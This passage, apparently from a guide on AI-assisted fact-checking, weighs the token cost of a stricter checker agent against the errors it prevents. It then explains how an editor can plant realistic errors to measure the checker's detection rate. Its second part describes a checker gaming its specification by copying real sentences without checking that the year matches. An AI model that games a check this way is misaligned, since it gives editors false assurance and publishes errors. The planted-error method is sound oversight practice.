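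The new check is slower and more expensive. Suppose it uses 45,000 tokens per draft, up from 3,000. In the earlier example, a checker that adopted the worker's view half the time let an error through in 18 percent of drafts, compared with 6 percent for one that worked from the sources. If the new check achieves all of that improvement, checking 100 drafts takes 4.2 million extra tokens and lets through 12 fewer errors, or 350,000 tokens for each error avoided. The UT Austin slides recommend using a second agent if the chance that it finds something new, multiplied by the cost of missing it, exceeds the cost of the review. A magazine that would have to print a correction might find the new check worthwhile. For an internal memo, checking five random links might be enough.

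The checker can still game the new specification. It could open each page, search for the number and copy the sentence containing it without noticing that the sentence describes a different year. The script would accept the row because the page, passage and figure are all real.

The editor can test for this by occasionally planting an error, such as a correct figure with the wrong year, in the copy that goes to the checker, while keeping the true version for publication. Planted errors should look like the mistakes workers actually make, or the checker may learn to spot only the planted ones. If it catches eight out of ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 49 to 94 percent, so she will need to plant many more errors to tell a good checker from a mediocre one.
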